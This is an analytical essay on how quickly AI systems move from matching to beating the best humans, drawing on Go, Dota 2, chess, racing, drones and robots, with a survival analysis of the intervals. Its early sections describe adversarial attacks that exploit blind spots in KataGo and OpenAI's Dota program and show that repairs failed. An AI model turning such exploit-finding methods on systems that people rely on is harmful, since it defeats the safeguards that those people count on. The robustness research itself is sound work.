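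The adversary is a very poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on the public server KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice on the research team beat it twice.

Elo ratings can't describe the adversary's strength. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of 623 points, and KataGo is over 600 points above the best human, so the adversary should be more than 1,200 points above the best human. That conclusion is wrong because Elo treats strength as a single quantity, and the adversary has only one skill, which works on one kind of opponent.

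Some of the dates for Go and Dota 2 also depend on chains of matches between programs. I think these dates still hold, because AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's Rerun trained only against themselves and so could not have specialised in the weaknesses of the programs they beat. But if a program has practised against the one it beats, its lead is weak evidence of how strong it is against humans.

### The human wins of 2023

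Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and used the same idea without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games. His opponent was a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. Wilson's method puts his true win rate between about 70% and 99%. According to *Human games*, the research team's page of game records, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

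Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations a move. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 simulations a move, but this is weaker evidence because an evenly matched player could also win that many by chance.

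A person could exploit the weakness once a computer had found it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used either trick before. Other people later used the ring attack on several programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with a ring in them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different ring when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move.

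In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own on later versions of KataGo. In one of the new defences, they alternated between attacking and repairing the program for nine rounds, and it played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary.

The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes small neighbouring areas of the board and combines the results. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that, with 32,768 simulations a move, it plays at the level of top humans.

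New adversaries beat all of these programs in a large share of games:

| Program | Defence | Simulations a move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
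| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. All the other adversaries in the table used some form of ring. People find these rings about equally easy to defend against, but each one was partly new to the programs.

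The transformer's losses show that the convolutional network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side tries to capture the ring, and misjudging it has no consequences.

The repairs had some effect. The adversary that won 81% of games against the retrained KataGo at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. At 65,536 simulations, even the best attack on that program lost more games than it won. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the repairs over the nine rounds. A full repair may therefore be possible with a faster way of finding attacks, but none of these programs had been fully repaired by mid-2024, and a human expert could still carry out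 several of the attacks.

### The world number one against KataGo, 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. Before the match he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

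Shin had prepared in the ordinary way. He lost the first game, and said that an unusual second move by KataGo had made a month of study useless. In the second game he steered play into a known sequence of 53 moves that settled about a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with a two-stone handicap. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

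The time limits favoured Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Three games are also too few to prove much, and Shin said he couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with two handicap stones.

Pelrine, an amateur, gave a program nine handicap stones and won, while Shin, the best player in the world, received two and won narrowly. The programs and conditions were different, so the handicaps aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that exploiting a known weakness can help much more than skill at the game. Reports of Shin's match describe territory and fighting but no ring attacks, so his result doesn't show whether the 2026 version of KataGo still has the weakness.

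### Dota 2, one against one

OpenAI had run into the same problem in 2017, before OpenAI Five, with a program that played one-against-one Dota 2. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the program "beats the world's top professionals" under standard tournament rules. *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, gives the full record.

| Date in 2017 | Opponent | Program's wins and losses |
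|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | First win |
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt, professional | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C, professional | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy, a top professional | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, the top one-against-one player | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion, on stage | 2–0 |

Pajkatt won his game by buying a healing item unusually early, which the program had never faced in training. OpenAI added that purchase to the training games. The company kept changing the program all week, and the version that played Dendi beat the previous day's version in 60% of games. Sumail called the program he played unbeatable, but he also played the version from the day before and apparently won two games out of three.

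OpenAI then let players at the world championship try to beat the program by any means, and they played over 1,000 games. Three methods worked. Some players got the game's computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until the program's tower fell. Others bought two items that made them faster and scored an early kill, after which they needed only one more to win. The third method was to land several difficult hits in the opening moments, which takes so much skill that it is hardly a trick. OpenAI doesn't say how many games people won, so we can't compare their win rate with the professionals' results.

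The program's narrow training explains why the first two methods worked. OpenAI limited it to a few dozen sets of purchases, and it practised against copies of itself, which never led soldiers around the map. OpenAI thought it could fix these faults as it had fixed the one Pajkatt exploited, but was already concentrating on the five-a-side game.

### Was KataGo superhuman?

On one view, KataGo was superhuman, because the word means stronger than the best people in normal play, and Shin's need for a head start supports that. Defenders of this view can also argue that the test was lopsided, since the adversary played a million games against an opponent that couldn't learn. Nobody has ever studied a human champion that way, and a champion might have blind spots too.

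Pelrine's wins weaken this defence, because he needed only the adversary's game records and his own practice. A human champion who lost to a ring attack would also watch for it in the next game, while a fixed program repeats the mistake. On the other view, a program is not superhuman if a prepared person can beat it repeatedly, because the object of the game is to win and all of Pelrine's moves were legal.

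The disagreement is largely about whether learning from defeat is part of the skill being compared. If it is, a frozen program lacks an ability that every professional has. Counting the developers as part of the system only slightly reduces this disadvantage, because new attacks still worked after they retrained KataGo.

The closing interval depends heavily on whether the system must beat only normal play or also opponents who have prepared for it. If normal play is the standard, Go still took ten to 14 months. One-against-one Dota 2 took three days, from the wins over professionals on 7 August to the 6–0 against Sumail, or about a month if counted from the first win over the semi-professional. If the system must also beat prepared opponents, the interval for Go began in March 2016 and was still open more than eight years later, in mid-2024. The Dota 2 interval never closed under that standard,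 as far as the published games show.

No one has published an attack of this kind on AlphaGo. But Wang and colleagues cite other researchers whose adversary won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, running 800 simulations a move. They estimate that this copy was between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman in strength, so the result is suggestive at best.

I think normal play is the better standard for dating progress, with results against prepared opponents reported separately. A date based on prepared opponents may have to be revised whenever someone finds a new weakness. KataGo looked unbeatable for three years because nobody had searched properly for a weakness, and a system with no known weakness today may be in the same position. Performance against prepared opponents is still the right standard for anyone who has to rely on a system against people who want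 it to fail. The choice of standard doesn't affect time trials or running records, where no opponent can exploit the machine's weaknesses.

### A rematch protocol for robots

Opponents have had little chance to study physical machines. Only one of Ace's 2026 opponents came back for a second session, and MinChan Kim had just nine heats to exploit his opponent's tendency to crash. A proper rematch would need a fixed policy, many games, and a chance for the human to practice against the machine.

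The developers would first give a saved copy of the policy to an independent official. They could replace worn parts and recalibrate cameras, recording each change, but they couldn't retrain the policy. Otherwise a player may spend a week learning to beat a version that has since been replaced, as could easily have happened in the Dota 2 matches.

Each player would then play one set of games before any practice. They would next get recordings of the robot's past games and perhaps 20 hours of practice against the exact policy they will face, then play a second set of the same size. Researchers could also train an adversary against the policy in a simulator and show the players any weaknesses this reveals. Such a weakness might exist only in the simulator, so it would count only if a player could use it against the real robot.

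Suppose the robot's true win rate against a player is *p*₁ before practice and *p*₂ afterwards, with average *p*. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% level, each set needs about

n = [(1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂)]²

games. For a fall from 75% to 50%, the numerator is 1.342 + 0.557 = 1.899. Dividing by 0.25 and squaring gives 57.7, so each set needs 58 games. None of Ace's 2026 sessions had more than ten, so the games would have to spread over many days, which would also keep the player from tiring. The robot would need at least 37 wins in the second set to show that it was still better than the prepared player.

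The organisers should pay players for each win, as the Stratego researchers did. They could also let hundreds of amateurs look for tricks, as OpenAI did in its open event, and then teach the best tricks to professionals. If the developers retrain the robot afterwards, the new version needs its own test, with more time for the players to study it. The repairs to KataGo, for example, looked complete until someone trained a new adversary against them.

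## Comparing the intervals across tasks

In normal play, Go and Dota 2 programs went from matching the best people to beating them within a year. To judge whether that is fast, we can compare it with how long machines took when programmers wrote most of their knowledge by hand. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, published several studies of this in 2020. They measure the stretch from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players, which is much longer than the closing interval.

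### From beginner to champion

| Game | Start and its basis | End and its basis | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a program rated about 800 | 2006, top program's rating passes the top human's | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987, programs better than beginners | 2017, the Ke Jie match and games between programs | Over 30 |
| Draughts | About 1956, a televised demonstration | 1994, six draws with the world champion | About 38 |
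| StarCraft | 1998, the impressions of people who write programs for the game | 2018, win over a professional ranked about 13th | About 21 |

Some of these endpoints are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) bases the start of the chess interval on an unsourced diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 Elo by about 1950. The interval ends in the year the program Rybka reached 2,902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. Rybka's rating came from a Swedish list of chess computers and Kasparov's from human tournaments, and Elo ratings from separate pools of players aren't strictly comparable.

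In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew with cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) concludes that Chinook was close to the best player's level, but still gives 1994 as the year of superhuman play, which six draws can't establish. A safer end date is somewhere between 1994 and 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer's team worked out how to play from the opening position without ever losing. The StarCraft figure is flawed because Korzekwa takes the start date from the original game and the end date from StarCraft II, which is a different game.

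The end date for Go depends on Grace's inference from games between two versions of AlphaGo. Grace assumes that the version that played Ke Jie could beat him in more than 11% of games. That assumption is safe because AlphaGo won all three games against him, and a program with only an 11% chance in each game would do that about once in 750 matches. The inference also depends on a less safe assumption, that a lead over another program carries over to games against people.

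Figures from DeepMind's David Silver show why. Andy Okun, reporting from the event where Ke Jie played, writes that AlphaGo Fan could give older programs such as Zen and Crazy Stone a head start of four stones, AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three, and AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten 9 dan professionals with a head start of four or five. If handicaps added up, Master would be ten stones stronger than the older programs and five or six stronger than a 9 dan professional. Yet in 2026 Shin Jin-seo needed only two stones to win two games out of three against KataGo, a much newer program. Shin is stronger than most 9 dans and had far more time to think, but that hardly accounts for a difference of three or four stones. Silver warned that handicaps between programs might not convert to handicaps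 against humans.

The year 2017 is probably right anyway. Master won 60 straight online games that winter, which is direct evidence for the date, and Scientific American reported that Ke Jie was among the players it beat.

### A narrow human range or a wide one?

AI Impacts collected these histories because of a dispute about AI in general. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, draws a scale of intelligence. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all sit near its left end, and the line extends far to the right. The two humans' brains have the same parts, and Yudkowsky argues that the difference in their design is tiny compared with how much either differs from a chimpanzee's. The two seem far apart to us because we deal only with other people.

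People often argue that if the two designs are so similar, developers who can build the first mind will soon build the second. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this inference. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars with the same design, some of which barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. Fixing one might take an afternoon, since nearly all the design work is already done. But an inventor whose first home-made vehicle has just matched the slowest car in the yard might need two centuries to match the fastest. Harmful mutations could similarly make some human brains work badly. Ability would then vary widely among very similar brains, even if a better one were very hard to design.

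Estimates of how wide the human range is also differ. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a finding that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. It also notes that the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. A commenter in *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, in which the best and worst of 1,000 people often differed only two- or threefold. But neither kind of ratio can be converted into the number of years a system takes to cross the range. Humanoid robots more than tripled their half-marathon speed in twelve months, a larger change than the differences Wechsler often found.

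The chess and Go figures also mix ability with practice, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Grace's article about crossing human level. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, estimates that Lee Sedol has played about 50,000 games of Go. A beginner has played almost none. If everyone had trained as hard as Lee, the ranks would probably be much closer together, and programs would have crossed them in less time.

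Grace concedes that board games may be a special case, and in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) she roughly calculates how general AI might differ. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled in power. Human brain sizes have a standard deviation of about 10%, so a brain twice as large would be about seven standard deviations above average. Brain size has a correlation of roughly a third with intelligence, so this would add about two standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess skill, and one standard deviation of skill is about 300 points, the larger brain would gain around 300 points. An AI that scaled this way would gain five to ten times as much from each doubling as chess programs did, and at the same pace of hardware improvement would cross the chess range in five to ten years instead of 49.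 Grace calls each of these correlations problematic, and they are based on differences between people rather than the effects of enlarging a brain.

Outside games, the measured intervals are shorter. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classification took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates that language models passed the average human on technical and scientific tests in late 2022 and forecasts that they will reach top performers about five years later, in October 2027, though it has little data on human performance.

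Yudkowsky has since written that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. The histories of game-playing programs support AI Impacts on that point, but AI can move through most of the human range slowly and still cover the last part quickly. Go programs, for example, spent most of their thirty years below professional level.

### The last stretch in chess

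Chess computers did not go quickly from matching the best humans to beating them. In November 1988, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, becoming the first computer to defeat a grandmaster in a tournament. It shared first place in the event, ahead of several grandmasters and the former world champion Mikhail Tal, which is good evidence that it was human-competitive.

| Date | Contest | Computers' score | Share |
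|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Harvard Cup, four grandmasters | 2½ of 16 | 16% |
| 1995 | Harvard Cup, six grandmasters | 12½ of 36 | 35% |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 3½ of 6 | 58% |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz against Vladimir Kramnik | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 2003 | Two programs against Kasparov | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 2004 and 2005 | Team events in Bilbao | 16½ of 24 | 69% |
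| 2005 | Hydra against Michael Adams | 5½ of 6 | 92% |
| December 2006 | Deep Fritz against Kramnik | 4 of 6 | 67% |

Deep Blue won its 1997 match with two wins, one loss and three draws, and the next three matches in the table against world-class champions were all drawn. Preparation may explain some of this. Kramnik had months to practise against a copy of his 2002 opponent, while Kasparov had asked for Deep Blue's recent games but did not get them.

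The results of 2004 and 2005 are much clearer, with the programs winning 16 games and losing two in Bilbao and against Adams. If the two sides had been equal, the programs would have had about a 1 in 1,500 chance of winning at least 16 of those 18 decisive games. The second loss, to Ruslan Ponomariov in November 2005, is the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) also dates definitive superhuman chess to 2005. The closing interval for chess was therefore about 17 years, or just under ten counting from Deep Blue's first win against Kasparov in a single game.

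By AI Impacts' figures, the top chess program's rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and by about 47 a year from then until 2020. At 43 points a year, a program needs almost nine years to go from an expected score of 25% against a given player to 75%. AlphaGo gained about 115 points a month, measured against its own earlier versions, so it needed just over three months for the same improvement.

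Even before AlphaGo, programs that developed their own strategies went from human-level to superhuman play faster than chess programs did. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes TD-Gammon, an IBM program that learned backgammon by self-play and passed the average human in 1992. Its successors were superhuman by the late 1990s or early 2000s. In two-player no-limit poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that the program Claudico finished behind professionals in 2015, by a margin small enough to count as a statistical tie. Its successor Libratus beat four professionals easily in 2017.

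### One dating rule for all the tasks

Intervals from different projects are comparable only if they are all measured by the same rule. In the table below, each interval starts at the first contest in which a system beat top experts or scored within their range. It ends at the first contest that makes it unlikely, at about the 5% level, that the best available people were still as good as the system in normal play. The dates are when the contests took place, not when the results were published. Games between programs count as evidence if the winner had not trained against the loser.

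Under this rule, the interval for five-a-side Dota 2 ends with Rerun and lasts ten months. Ending it with the win over OG would make it eight. An open interval runs to the last published test, so the one for table tennis runs to Ace's match against Hirano, even though Sony reported nothing stronger over the following seven weeks.

| Task | Human-competitive | Superhuman | Closing interval | Training time | Setting | Who ran the latest test |
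|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, mostly hand-written | November 1988 | November 2005 | 17 years | None | Simulated | Event organisers |
| Go | March 2016 | January 2017 | 10 months | 36 hours (AlphaGo Zero) | Simulated | Developer |
| Dota 2, one against one | 7 August 2017 | 10 August 2017 | 3 days | – | Simulated | Developer |
| Dota 2, five a side | August 2018 | June 2019 | 10 months | Up to two months (Rerun) | Simulated | Developer |
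| StarCraft II | December 2018 | Open | At least 10 months | – | Simulated | Developer, on a public ladder |
| Gran Turismo, team races | July 2021 | October 2021 | 111 days | Over a week | Simulated | Developer |
| Stratego | 2022 | 2025 | About 3 years | 11 days | Simulated | Developer |
| Marble labyrinth | 2023 | 2023 | A few hours at most | 6 hours | Physical | Developer |
| Drone racing | June 2022 | Open | At least 43 months | 50 minutes (Swift) | Physical | Public league |
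| Table tennis | March 2026 | Open | At least 4 weeks | – | Physical | Developer, with outside umpires |
| Half-marathon | Between two yearly races | April 2026 at the latest | Under 12 months | – | Physical | Public race |
| Full-size racing cars | Not by November 2025 | Not by November 2025 | Not begun | – | Physical | Public league |

(Training times are for the run named or for the final system, and a dash marks a missing figure.)

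In the half-marathon, both thresholds fell between two yearly races, so the rule would date them to the same day and give an interval of zero. The table instead gives the year between the races as an upper limit, though the true interval may have been only weeks.

The Gran Turismo interval is the least certain of the closed ones, because it depends on three races against four drivers. Some tasks have no row because nobody can date the start of their interval. The program for Barrage, the small version of Stratego, was already ahead when it first played top players. The programs in the simulated dogfights were also ahead from the start, at least against the pilots they faced. Atari has no row because it is a collection of games, each with its own human standard.

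### Does a good simulator explain the difference?

Access to a fast, accurate simulator may explain some of the difference between tasks, but not all of it. In all six of the learned games, the program practises in the game itself, so it trains under the same conditions it competes in. Five of those six intervals have closed, compared with two of the five for physical tasks. But StarCraft II is still open despite having a perfect simulator, and Stratego took three years with one. CyberRunner learned the marble labyrinth in six hours without a hand-built simulator.

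Quick training doesn't guarantee a short interval either. Swift trained in 50 minutes, less than any other system in the table, but drone racing has the longest interval of the learned tasks. Rerun took up to two months to train, and the interval for Dota 2 was ten months. A simulator can produce the next policy sooner, but researchers still have to wait for the next race. The drones' simulators also left out many of the faults that caused crashes.

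### Hardware and money

Hardware limits explain the intervals for drones and cars well. In running, hardware probably had the opposite effect, because stronger motors and better cooling helped the robots while the human record did not change.

Faster hardware also accounted for much of the improvement in chess programs. If computers doubled in power every two years, Grace's 30 to 60 points per doubling amount to 15 to 30 points a year, between a third and 70% of the rate at which chess programs improved. Much of AlphaGo's progress came instead from better design, which a team can change faster than the industry can double the power of its chips. Between the matches with Lee Sedol and the online games, DeepMind cut the hardware it used in play from 48 specialised chips to four, and the program still gained over 1,100 points.

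Money and attention have a less consistent effect. Large teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Sony all closed intervals within a year. But Stratego's final training run cost only a few thousand dollars, so expensive computing can't have caused its three-year delay. Too few people may have been working on it, or the method may have been hard to find. Chess still took 17 years despite decades of attention, and the interval for full-size racing cars has not started, even with a well-funded league.

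Money also affects what we can measure, because it pays for contests. We can report a three-day interval for OpenAI's program only because the company arranged matches against six professionals within five days in August 2017. The program might have improved just as fast without those matches, but its interval would have looked like weeks or months. The StarCraft interval may be open only because nobody has published a long series against the best players.

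### Opponents who fight back

The best evidence on whether opponents cause delay comes from comparing the same system with and without them. Gran Turismo Sophy beat top drivers in time trials 111 days before it beat a team of them in head-to-head races. Autonomous drones had probably flown a course without opponents faster than former world champions by April 2025, but still lost a series to MinChan Kim in January 2026. The hardware and the developers' resources were similar for both kinds of contest, at least within each event, so the opponent is a plausible cause of the delay.

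An opponent can make a system's rare failures decisive, as Kim did with the drone's crashes. The intervals were short for the half-marathon and the marble game, where the target was a fixed human time. The racing cars are an exception, since Daniil Kvyat was faster than the autonomous car over a single unobstructed lap.

The opponent is the best supported of the four explanations, because the comparisons within Gran Turismo and drone racing hold much else constant. The other three are harder to separate, because most of the simulated tasks also had well-funded developers and most of the physical ones had hardware problems. With this overlap, eleven learned tasks are too few to estimate how many months each factor adds.

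### Famous successes

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) claims that once AIs reach human level at a task, they tend to outcompete people quickly, and gives Go as its example. Go fits the claim, but it was likely to, because writers remember it partly for how quickly and completely AI won. Someone who started from StarCraft II or drone racing would have reached a different conclusion.

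Developers also select cases. A company can postpone a match it expects to lose, or withhold the score of one it loses in private. Public races reduce this problem because the organisers announce the date beforehand, which is probably why two of the least flattering rows in the table, drones and cars, come from public leagues.

A list of tasks drawn up before the results were known is a better check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of AI researchers, asked about a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. It also asked about AI outscoring professional testers on all Atari games, beating the best people at new levels of the mobile game Angry Birds, and folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* repeated the last three and included StarCraft II.

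Results on these tasks are mixed. A robot running at the half-marathon winner's average speed would cover five kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has run it, but nobody has staged that exact race. In 2020, Agent57 outscored the human tester usually used as the baseline on 57 Atari games. It is still unclear whether a system has beaten the best humans at StarCraft II. Angry Birds has an AI competition that aims to beat the best humans, but the game rarely comes up in arguments about how fast machines overtake people. Its place on the later list doesn't prove that the task was still undone in 2024, since that list also included Atari.

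### Counting the open intervals

Averaging only the finished intervals makes progress look faster, even if they are dated correctly. This average would exclude drone racing, whose interval is still open after at least 43 months. Counting that interval as exactly 43 months would also be wrong, because it will end up longer.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered, and a standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method. It estimates the share of cases that last longer than a given time. Whenever an interval closes, the method multiplies the running estimate by

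1 − 1/n

where *n* is the number of intervals known to have lasted at least that long. An open interval counts towards *n* until its last test and then drops out.

Ten of the learned tasks in the table have begun an interval, and seven have closed it. Taking the half-marathon at its upper limit of 12 months, the share that lasts longer than a year is

9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.30

The factors stand for the labyrinth, one-against-one Dota 2, Gran Turismo, Go, five-a-side Dota 2 and the half-marathon. Table tennis drops out of the calculation after the second factor and StarCraft II after the fifth. Of the seven closed intervals, only Stratego's (14%) lasted longer than a year, so including the open cases doubles the estimated share of intervals longer than a year.

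The median of the closed intervals and the Kaplan–Meier median are both about ten months, but they agree only because running is assumed to have taken 12 months. If the running robots went from matching to beating the best humans in two weeks, the median of the closed intervals falls to 111 days, while the Kaplan–Meier median stays at about ten months. With ten cases, one change can move these figures a long way, so they are more useful for showing the direction of the bias than for predicting the next task.

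Even the corrected estimate may understate how long the interval lasts. The method assumes that when testing ends is unrelated to how much longer the interval would have lasted, but a developer may stop arranging matches because progress has become difficult. All ten intervals also began in 2016 or later, so none of the closed ones can have lasted more than about ten and a half years. Any task that will take as long as chess did is still among the open cases.
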